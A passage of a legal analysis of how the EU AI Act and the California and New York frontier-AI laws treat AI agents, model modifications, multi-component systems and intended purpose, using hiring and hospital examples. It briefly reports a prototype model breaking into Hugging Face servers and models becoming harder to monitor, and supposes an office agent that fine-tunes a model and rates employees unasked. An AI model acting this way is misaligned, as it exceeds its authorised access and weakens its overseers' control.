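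Uuk writes that the Commission sent a further, more specific round of questions in November, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The question about the number of incidents should cover RubyGems, whether or not OpenAI had to report it. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That same month, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves.

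The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would directly test the Commission's lifecycle reading, and the companies would have good reason to rely on Article 2(8).

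### Private previews and A/B tests

Companies also let outsiders use unreleased versions on purpose. CERRE describes three common practices. In a private preview, a provider gives selected organisations access before the commercial release. On comparison platforms such as LMArena, members of the public rate answers from competing models, some of them unreleased. In an A/B test, the provider of an existing service sends randomly chosen users to an updated version and compares the results.

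A private preview looks much more like supply than the Hugging Face incident does, because the provider agrees, in the course of business, to let another organisation use its model. This holds even if access is free or only ten customers have it. The provider's best reply is that supply requires a finished product and that it is still collecting feedback on this one. That reply becomes less convincing once customers rely on the preview for real work. Comparison platforms are easier to defend as testing because people visit them to evaluate models, but anyone who opens the site can still use the model.

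If duties begin only at supply, a developer that offers a model to customers may take on the full set of model duties, while one whose prototype breaks into strangers' servers does not. This odd result is perhaps the best practical argument for the Commission's reading.

CERRE warns that counting every external test as real-world testing or as supply would heavily burden providers that update their models constantly. It also warns that a very generous exemption would undermine the Act, since a company could keep a widely used model in "preview" indefinitely. The threshold matters most for general-purpose models because they have no equivalent of the Article 60 route. Their developer is either exempt or subject to all the duties that apply to its model.

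An A/B test raises a different problem, because the users are already customers. CERRE says one could describe the test as either development work on the new version or deployment of a modified system. The first description is hard to accept from the user's side, because someone who asks for a ranking of applicants and acts on it has used the new version. If the system is high-risk and the update is a substantial modification, the provider would need a new conformity assessment before the test.

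Suppose the vendor of a purpose-built hiring system moves one in twenty customers to a new version, and one of those customers is an employer with 200 applicants for a vacancy. Under Article 60, the employer's agreement would probably not be enough. The test affects the applicants most directly, so the vendor would arguably need their informed consent too. The vendor of a general office agent could not use Article 60, because it did not sell a high-risk system. Nor could a vendor that had classified its tool as merely preparatory and therefore not high-risk, although the authorities can challenge that classification. The applicants might face the same untested ranking in all three cases, but only the first vendor has a regulated way to test it on them.

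## When a model counts as new

The AI Act regulates models separately from AI systems. Connecting more tools to an agent or letting it start subagents changes the system, even if the agent becomes much more capable, while retraining changes the model. Whether a model counts as new depends mainly on training, and most of what an agent does at runtime involves no training.

### Why models have their own rules

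The same language model may be used in a tutoring app, a coding tool and a hiring system, sold by three companies that had no part in training it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this position in the supply chain as the reason for having separate rules for such models. Companies that build on a general-purpose model need to understand it to make a working product and meet their own obligations, so its provider must document it for them and for regulators. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities.

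Deployers, importers and distributors can all have duties for an AI system, but only the provider has duties for a model. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. The employer does not have to check that the model complies.

The Commission relies heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language, or generate images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

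### New versions from the same developer

The European Commission treats everything that a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, however much the developer trains it afterwards, so a product launched under a new name may legally be an old model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the preliminary guidelines also had a compute test for developers that modified their own models, set at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The final version has no such test. The Commission explains that developers change their models constantly and that for now "it is hard to define a good boundary" between versions.

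Some recent releases may therefore not have to comply yet. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, and a release in late 2026 can benefit from this delay if it is based on an old enough pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

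The provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its life and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing the risks. A developer that already has these duties therefore gains little from a finding that its latest version is not a new model. An outside company that modifies someone else's model has much more at stake, because it has either a provider's duties or no model duties at all.

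### One third of the original training compute

Under the guidelines, an outside company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose that a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is then at 10²⁵. The guidelines include a rough formula for the training compute of many large language models, which shows how much data a modifier would need to reach it:

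training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. Retraining normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier reaches one third of the original compute by using about one third as many tokens, here 3.3 trillion. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised dataset, might use a billion tokens. That takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the amount needed to reach the one-third threshold.

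Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. For the model in the example, this makes the test three times stricter than it would be if the modifier knew the training compute.

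The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties for such models.

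Adding tools, prompts, memory or subagents uses no training compute, so it never crosses the compute threshold. Even if a company gave the model a web browser, a bank account and a hundred subagents, the training compute to compare with 10²⁵ would still be zero.

It is more natural to treat new tools as a change to the system, which has its own test of substantial modification, than as a change to the model. Under the Act's scheme, a developer adds tools to a model to build a system, and the Commission justifies the one-third threshold entirely in terms of additional training. Someone could object that the one-third test is only indicative, and that the underlying question is whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly, as they seem to have when a model can suddenly move money. But that question arises only if a modifier has first modified the model itself.

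The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but chose it partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It also expects few modifications to meet the test at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". This is a reasonable defence of the test for ordinary fine-tuning, but not for agents, because their capabilities can grow a great deal while training compute stays the same.

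### An agent that retrains a model

Some agents can train models as well as use them. Suppose the office agent in the hiring example collects the company's past hiring decisions and fine-tunes a model to imitate them, without anyone at the company asking it to.

The first consideration is where the training takes place. If the agent downloads a model and trains it on the company's own servers, the company is the modifier. If the agent uses the developer's online fine-tuning service, the developer may keep control of the weights (the model's learned parameters). The guidelines treat that control as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer did, the result is just another version of its existing model.

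Even on its own servers, the company is unlikely to reach the threshold with a large model. The guidelines estimate compute from the number of chips, how long they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would occupy 1,000 chips for nearly eight months, an expense the company would probably notice.

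The threshold is easier to reach with a small model, because it is a third of the original model's training compute. One example in the guidelines is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained with about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 5 × 10²², which an agent with a generous cloud budget could complete in about twelve days on 100 of the same chips. The company might then become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Even if the model never leaves the company, using it to rank applicants can count as placing it on the market, because the ranking affects their rights.

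The Commission made the threshold relative because a fixed one would treat similar modifications differently. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. But the relative threshold is awkward for agents, because extensive retraining can make a small, fairly weak model count as new, while a much more powerful model doesn't count as new when it gains access to a company's entire computer system.

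For models with systemic risk, training compute includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer later discards. If an agent attempts a task 100 times and someone trains the model on the best ten attempts, the compute for all 100 counts. Ordinary use of the agent can therefore add to the total, but only if the model is trained on its outputs. The guidelines do not specify whether repeated small modifications are added together. Even if they are, an agent that fine-tuned the larger model on a billion tokens every night would take about nine years to reach the threshold.

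### Do the systemic-risk rules close the gap?

The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, and the Commission says such factors can be decisive.

The Commission's power to designate a model is useful if a fairly small model turns out to be unusually good at running agents. It adds little for agents built on the most capable models, which are already above the threshold. Designation places duties on the model's developer, not on the company that connected the tools, and those duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. One employer's agent finding a CV-scoring service would be a strange reason to designate a model.

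Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers of models with systemic risk show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists autonomous operation, tool use and interaction with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories agree to consider the software that others may integrate their model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by training compute or by changes in what the model can access.

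Before release, each signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation. The code's examples include "access to additional tools" and a material change in how AI systems use the model. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed version on the market.

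Under the code, versions of a model with different tools are still versions of the same model, so a developer may have to reassess a model that nobody regards as new. This approach seems to fit agents better than the compute test, because it depends on what the model can do rather than how it gained that ability.

However, the code leaves two parts of the gap open. First, a developer may not know which services its model is being used with. OpenAI knows when it gives its own model a browser, but the developer of the model inside the office agent may never learn that the agent found a new scoring service. The developer can reply that it doesn't need to know about each service if it has assessed what happens when agents connect to unfamiliar ones. That reply is fair for general dangers such as hacking, but less convincing for dangers that depend on the particular combination of services.

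The other is the kind of risk. The code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but a risk is systemic only if it significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. An unfair ranking of 200 applicants for one vacancy would not normally qualify.

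The systemic-risk rules therefore close much of the gap for a developer that gives a frontier model dangerous new abilities, but very little of it for the hiring example. More detailed criteria for systemic risk may not arrive soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved these criteria down the list.

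### "Deploy" in California and New York

California and New York also regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but their laws set separate duties for deployment and for internal use. Both laws cover "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this total includes later training and fine-tuning as well as the original run. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve would therefore cross the threshold, although in the EU the improved version would still be the same model. The model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example falls outside both US laws, even though the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

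California's *SB 53* defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. This definition settles some cases that are hard to decide under the AI Act. For example, a preview that customers rely on for everyday work is probably a deployment, while access for an outside safety tester is not.

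Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a frontier model that is new or "substantially modified". The report must include information such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

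The law does not define "substantially modified". A developer that releases an existing model with powerful new tools could argue that only the surrounding software has changed. The text gives this argument some support, since the compute threshold refers to further training and fine-tuning. But the report is meant to inform the public about the risks of what the developer is releasing, and new tools can change those risks more than a month of fine-tuning does. Without a definition, a cautious developer would publish a new report.

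California regulates developers' internal use of their models separately, so its duties apply whether or not that use counts as deployment. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight (DLA Piper, 2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. If OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, these duties arguably applied even though OpenAI never released the prototype. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule on internal use.

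New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a form quite different from the one the legislature first passed. The original version counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the earlier text in full.

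New York's amended law follows California's closely, so "deployment" under it probably means supplying a model to others. It probably also requires a transparency report for new and substantially modified models, and a framework that covers internal use. The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it can cover a model kept within its developer's New York offices.

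Neither state's rules on internal use would cover an ordinary employer that uses someone else's model to rank applicants, because those rules concern what developers do with their own frontier models.

### The subagent on another vendor's model

In step (c) of the hiring example, one subagent runs on another vendor's model. If the subagent only sends that model instructions and receives text, nobody has trained anything. The second vendor's model is normally on the EU market already, and combining two models does not create a new one. Light fine-tuning would not create one either. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats a company that builds a product on a model it reaches online and fine-tunes modestly as the provider of an AI system, with no model duties.

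The answer is the same under the US laws. The second vendor deployed its model when it first offered the model to others, and California's definition expressly includes offering a model for "combination with other software". The vendor has to publish its report by then, before anyone knows what software the model will be combined with. The employer and the office agent's vendor have no duties under either law unless they have trained frontier models themselves.

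In one case, step (c) could make the employer a model provider without any training. Some developers do not want their models used in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded such use and another company still builds the model into a system that it puts into service there, the second company counts as the model's provider. An agent that chooses a model from an online directory may not check the licence for such a clause.

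The guidelines assume that a company integrates a model deliberately, and it is debatable whether starting a subagent puts a new system into service. If it does, the employer could have to tell regulators how a model it had never heard of was trained. The vendor of the office agent could largely prevent this by restricting which models the agent can call.

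## Which components count as one AI system

Combining two models does not create a new model, but the combination may be a single AI system. By step (c) of the hiring example, the office agent consists of an orchestrator, three subagents, two vendors' models and an outside scoring service. The AI Act's definition of an AI system gives no way to tell whether these components form one system or several.

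If each subagent is a separate system, each needs its own classification and, if it is high-risk, its own technical file, conformity assessment and provider. If the subagents are parts of the office agent, they share its classification, and one assessment has to cover how they work together. Treating them separately can be more lenient, because the Act exempts systems that do only minor work in a high-risk area, such as sorting files by type. A vendor could try to divide a hiring product into pieces that each look minor.

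### The single-system rule

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission proposed a rule for when several AI systems count as one, in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. If the systems form part of a more complex one and "their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision", then "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system" for high-risk classification. The rule appears in the chapter on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

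The draft rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by how they design a system. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring product as three modules. An extraction module copies qualifications from CVs into a table, a matching module marks which of them the job requires, and a sorting module orders the applicants by number of matches. Together the modules produce a shortlist, so the vendor has to classify them as one high-risk system, even though it could argue that each module only tidies up data.

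Without the rule, the vendor could try to rely on Article 6(3). This provision exempts a system from high-risk classification if it is intended only for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a person has already finished, for detecting patterns in past human decisions, or for preparing an assessment. The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data, can never use the exemption. Under the draft, a module that would qualify on its own loses the exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of a decision.

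The European Commission extends the principle to agentic AI systems "that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as the actions or components together serve an intended high-risk purpose. In its separate answer on agents, it notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, a description that fits an orchestrator and its subagents. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the rule "a particularly helpful signal" as such systems become more common.

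The guidelines are still a draft, so the wording may change. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gave the end of the year as the planned date for the final version, and the Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December. Like the Commission's other guidelines, the final version would not bind a court. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so the draft is the best available indication of how they will count systems.

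### Parts that stay separate

The rule does not cover every component an agent uses. A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence someone's case. A component falls outside the high-risk category altogether if it is genuinely separable, was put into service independently, and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

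The passage does not define "genuinely separable". Technical separation cannot be enough, because a company can disconnect almost any online tool from an agent, including one that scores CVs. The Commission's hiring examples suggest that how a component's output affects the decision matters more. Systems are exempt if they only schedule interviews, or if they check an applicant's bar membership against an official register and return "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A system that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it.

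On this reading, the calendar in step (a) stays separate if it only finds times for applicants the manager has already chosen. It would become part of the selection if the agent used it to decide whom to invite, for example by dropping anyone who was unavailable that week. Many calendar tools contain no AI and need no classification of their own, but their output can still matter when assessing the whole system.

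In another paragraph of the draft, the Commission denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. On a literal reading, a scheduling system would lose its exemption simply because an agent calls it. But the paragraph cites an earlier one about natural persons, which looks like a numbering mistake for the single-system rule. If so, the conditions of that rule presumably apply here too. The literal reading would also make the Commission's provision for separable functions almost irrelevant to any product that uses agents.

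### Four systems in one hospital

In the hospital example from CERRE, every part is already high-risk and has passed its own assessment, but the combination can still go wrong. The full version, by Daniel Schnurr, has four AI systems from different vendors, which the hospital connects through its clinical information system:

- System A estimates, before surgery, a patient's risk of major complications or of death within 30 days.
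- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious with patients whom A has rated high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward. It sets tight alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff do not face constant alarms.
- System D helps staff to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

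After A's planned recalibration, B as well as C may receive scores outside the range on which its own vendor validated it.

A more accurate score from A could make the ward less safe. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for many patients over 80. After the update, it correctly moves one of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, and C loosens that patient's alarm threshold. If C's vendor tested the looser threshold mainly on younger patients, who may deteriorate more slowly, the alarm could come too late. Meanwhile, D might suggest moving the patient out of intensive care because C reports no problem.

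The substantial modification test does not help if we apply it to each system separately. A has changed, but its vendor planned the change in advance. Nobody has changed B, C or D. C's inputs are different, but an unusual input is not a change to the system that receives it.

Applying the test to all four systems together is more promising, because their combined behaviour has changed in a way that no assessment covered. But the draft single-system rule gives only limited support for this. The rule concerns classification, and all four systems are already high-risk. It also appears in the chapter on listed uses, while the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) covers regulated products, such as medical devices, in a separate chapter. Even if the rule applied, there is no initial assessment of the four systems together to compare the change with.

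The combined system has no obvious provider either. The hospital arguably built a larger system for its own use when it connected the four. But it could reply that it bought finished products and used them as their vendors intended, since B and C were designed to take a risk score as input. CERRE finds it unclear where to locate a substantial modification in such a case, and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the operator that combines their systems.

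Post-market monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal the problem. CERRE singles out Article 72, which governs this monitoring, as particularly relevant to connected systems. Where relevant, providers must monitor how their system interacts with other AI systems, so C's vendor should notice an increase in late alarms among elderly patients.

However, monitoring detects a problem only after the system has started to perform worse, perhaps after patients have been harmed. C's vendor may also not know that A has changed, because CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The hospital is the one party that deals with all four vendors, so it could ask for notice of every update and have B and C tested again before A's new version goes live. This would be sensible, but the test of substantial modification would not require it.

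### Combinations that nobody designed

In the hospital, people decided which system's output would go to which other system, but the office agent decides this itself, perhaps seconds before it uses the result. It is debatable whether the single-system rule fits such a combination.

Part of the wording suggests that the rule covers combinations of components that nobody planned. It applies if the components' combined purpose *or* their joint outputs influence a decision, and outputs can do that without anyone having planned the combination. The aim of preventing evasion also supports this reading, because a vendor could otherwise sell an agent with no hiring components and leave it to find them when a customer asks for a shortlist. Horion likewise reads the draft as requiring a classification that reflects the system as deployed.

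But other parts of the draft work only if someone can describe the whole system in advance. The sentence on agentic systems requires an *intended* high-risk purpose, and the European Commission expects the provider to assess the intended use before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. When the vendor supplied the office agent, the combination of an orchestrator, three subagents and a scoring service did not exist. It is also hard to determine the purpose of an agent that chooses its own tasks, but even if the purpose were clear, the vendor would not know which components to examine.

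The rule works better if "configuration" includes the combinations the vendor allows as well as those it has drawn up. A vendor whose agent can connect to any service on the internet would then have to consider how those connections might affect a hiring decision. No vendor can assess every service on the internet, but it can block whole categories, such as services that score people, and assess what remains. This reading goes beyond the text of the draft, although it is consistent with the Commission's aim.

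The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, already address a similar problem for agents that talk to people. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* explains that such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, even in a multi-agent architecture. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people directly, the provider should design the agent's architecture and instructions for that possibility.

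This approach suits disclosure because the same short statement works in almost any conversation. It is harder to apply to high-risk systems because a ranking's accuracy and fairness depend on the components that produce it. A general instruction to be fair is not evidence that a particular combination of components is fair.

Developers of the most capable models do have to examine some interactions between agents. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the research institute Mila, lists collusion and poor coordination among the tendencies they must evaluate. Those evaluations may show that a model tends to work badly with others, but they would not normally cover a specific combination such as three subagents and a CV-scoring service that an agent found that morning.

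### Written agreements with suppliers

Anyone assessing a combination of components needs information about its parts, and much of that information belongs to other companies. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, says that companies building agents need enough information from model and tool providers to test the full system.

Article 25(4) is meant to secure this information for high-risk systems. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except for developers of general-purpose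 models.

In the hospital example, an agreement between the vendors of A and C could require A's vendor to announce each recalibration and supply sample scores for testing. This assumes A counts as a component or service used in C. If the hospital connected A and C itself, the two vendors may never have dealt with each other.

An agent that finds its own tools creates a more basic difficulty. When the office agent connects to the CV-scoring service in step (b), nobody at the company has chosen the service or negotiated with its supplier. The agent may have accepted the supplier's standard terms by ticking a box. Those terms might count as a written agreement if contract law treats the agent's acceptance as the company's. But terms that cover only price and permitted use would not give the provider information about how the service scores applicants, or access to test it.

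The timing is also a problem, because a provider needs the information before its conformity assessment and must complete the assessment before the system is first used. If an agent discovers a tool at 10:00 and uses it to rank applicants at 10:01, the provider has no time to get the information or do the assessment.

The supplier may be equally unprepared if the agent picks a general service that compares any two documents and the supplier has never considered its use in hiring. CERRE notes that companies offering systems online to many customers may find it difficult, or even impossible, to monitor what all of them do. A company that offers a CV-scoring service, by contrast, should expect customers to use it for hiring, and may well have its own duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

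A supplier that forbids high-risk use may still have to cooperate under Article 25(4) when someone else's agent violates the ban. Article 25(2) normally requires a system's original provider to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one, but not if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in that way. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no such exception and asks for guidance on how the two provisions fit together.

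The most practical solution is probably to let an agent use a tool for high-risk work only if its supplier has already signed an agreement. The agent could choose freely among those tools but could not add a supplier by itself. This would make agents less flexible, which is a real drawback for general office work. The drawback seems acceptable for ranking job applicants, because without the agreement the provider may be unable to assess the tools it is using.

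### The three subagents

In step (c), the orchestrator divides 200 applicants among three subagents, which rank 67, 67 and 66 of them, and then merges the results. The single-system rule seems to cover this because the applicants compete for the same interviews. Although each subagent ranks different people, whether an applicant gets an interview depends on all three rankings. The manager's choice from the final list doesn't change this, since the European Commission requires only that an evaluation appreciably influence the decision.

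The example also shows why someone should assess the components together. Suppose each subagent scores applicants out of 100, and the one running on the other vendor's model gives scores eight points higher on average. It may rank its own 66 applicants correctly, but when the orchestrator merges the lists and selects the top ten, that group may get most of the interviews. Testing how well each subagent ranks its own group would not reveal the error.

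If the rule applies, starting the three subagents does not create new systems, and no subagent needs its own conformity assessment. The other vendor does not become the provider of the whole system just because one subagent runs on its model. If the whole system is high-risk, that vendor is a supplier under Article 25(4), and the provider needs a written agreement with it.

For a purpose-built hiring agent, step (c) is ordinary use if the original assessment covered subagents on that model. Otherwise, the provider has to ask whether the change is a substantial modification of the whole system. The office agent is a harder case because its vendor never assessed it for hiring. The rule makes the orchestrator and its subagents one system, but that system is high-risk only if ranking applicants is part of its intended purpose.

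## Intended purpose and agents that choose their own tasks

When a vendor first sells a general office agent, the agent's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The intended purpose is the use that the vendor specifies in its documentation and sales material, including the specific context and conditions of use (Article 3(12) of the AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission). This test works well if the vendor decides what the system will do, but it is harder to apply to an agent that receives a broad goal and chooses its own tasks.

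### Purpose, misuse and actual use

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant whose intended purpose is to draft replies to customers' emails, and a company uses it to judge which employees write the best replies. That use is outside the intended purpose, and it is reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act if the vendor could have expected it. The definition in Article 3(13) includes misuse that may result from interaction with other AI systems, so an agent that calls the assistant could also misuse it.

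The European Commission's draft guidelines make high-risk status depend on a system's intended purpose for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, subject to the exemptions for minor tasks. A vendor cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to approve every output. The status does not depend on actual use, so a hiring system is high-risk before anyone has used it. The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for foreseeable misuse, but foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk.

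Two of the Commission's examples show how much a tool's classification depends on its purpose. Both tools compare a CV with a job description, and their software could be almost identical. Recruiters use the first to score applicants, which makes it high-risk. A job seeker uses the second to improve a CV before applying. It is not high-risk because the job seeker controls it and nobody else sees its advice.

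Relying on intended purpose makes sense because providers need to know which rules apply before they supply a system, when there is no actual use to examine. But it also gives providers a lot of control over their own classification. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, Horion says that the way a provider describes a system will directly determine its regulatory status.

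### Agents sold for any task

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines limits that control. If a vendor's materials present its agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses. These materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies. The Commission says this applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The intended purpose of an agent advertised for every kind of work could therefore include hiring, even if the vendor never mentions it.

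To exclude hiring from an agent's intended purpose, a vendor has to describe the limit clearly and concretely, and consistently across all its materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough. If the vendor's terms of service forbid recruitment but a video on its website shows the agent producing a shortlist of applicants, the agent is still high-risk because the vendor's overall presentation promotes the forbidden use.

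Whether a general agent is high-risk is therefore settled when the vendor first supplies it, before it has called any tools. The agent is high-risk if the vendor did not exclude hiring, even for a customer that only uses it to book travel. If the vendor properly excluded hiring and the other listed uses, the agent is not high-risk at that point, even if it is good at ranking applicants.

One could object that paragraph 12 stretches the definition. Article 3(12) refers to a *specific* context, and a brochure offering help with "any office task" specifies almost nothing. The paragraph also uses foreseeability to decide what a provider intended, whereas the Act uses it to define misuse. The Commission can reply that a vendor who offers help with any task is offering help with hiring too, and that the law should not reward vagueness. This reply is convincing for an obvious use such as shortlisting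 job applicants, but less so for remote uses. Annex III covers eight areas, including border control, and a vendor of office software hardly intends its agent to assess asylum applications just because its brochure does not rule that out.

Article 25(1)(c) of the Act covers systems, including general-purpose ones, that were not high-risk until someone changed their intended purpose. The mention of general-purpose systems would be pointless if they were all high-risk from the start. It must therefore be possible to sell a general agent that is not high-risk, and the obvious way is to exclude the listed high-risk uses consistently. Most vendors will probably do this, because otherwise they would have to assess the agent for every listed use it could foreseeably serve.

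### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. It then has a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. In an example from CERRE, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, along with a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not altered the chat system technically. It becomes a provider because it has put the system to a listed use. (If the system was already high-risk, a change of purpose falls under the separate rule on substantial modification.)

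The article's wording is slightly odd, because the original provider specifies the intended purpose and a customer cannot change that specification. Presumably the article refers to a customer giving the system a new purpose. But then any use outside the provider's purpose could be either misuse or a change of purpose, and the Act does not define the boundary between them.

CERRE gives the borderline case of university teachers who use a general assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand against those answers. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use, and the assistant influences the marks without awarding them. CERRE does not think it is easy to say whether this support is close enough to the listed use.

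Under Article 25(2), the original provider must help the new one, unless the original provider has clearly forbidden such changes. This includes providing the necessary information and the technical access that can reasonably be expected, especially for the conformity assessment. CERRE wants guidance on what form such a restriction must take and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. It also notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about a change.

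A well-written exclusion therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk category at first supply and frees the vendor from helping a customer whose agent does the excluded work. That customer has a provider's duties without any right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's help, so its realistic choice is to stop. This is fair if the customer deliberately built a recruiting tool that the vendor had forbidden, but harsher if the customer did not know that the agent had started doing regulated work.

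### A regulated task that nobody chose

In the hiring example, the manager at least asked the agent to fill a vacancy. Suppose instead that a manager asks the office agent to clear a backlog of 900 customer complaints by Friday. The agent looks up how quickly each of twelve employees has answered past complaints, although nobody asked it to assess them. It then gives the urgent and difficult cases to the four fastest and the routine ones to everyone else.

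There is an argument that nobody is the provider of a high-risk system here:

1. Allocating tasks to employees on the basis of their individual behaviour is a high-risk use.
2. The vendor did not intend the agent for this use.
3. Under Article 25(1)(c), another party becomes the provider only by modifying the agent's intended purpose.
4. Nobody modified the purpose, because the agent chose the method itself.

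Therefore, the agent has done high-risk work, but it is not a high-risk system and nobody has a provider's duties for that work.

Premise 1 is sound. Annex III lists this kind of task allocation, and the European Commission counts responsiveness to customer requests and performance ratings as relevant behaviour. The Commission explains that how complex or visible work is distributed can affect promotion and income. Allocating one week of complaints may not affect anyone's career, but the draft covers "any individual task allocation" of this kind. The exemption for minor tasks is also unlikely to apply, because the agent profiles the employees.

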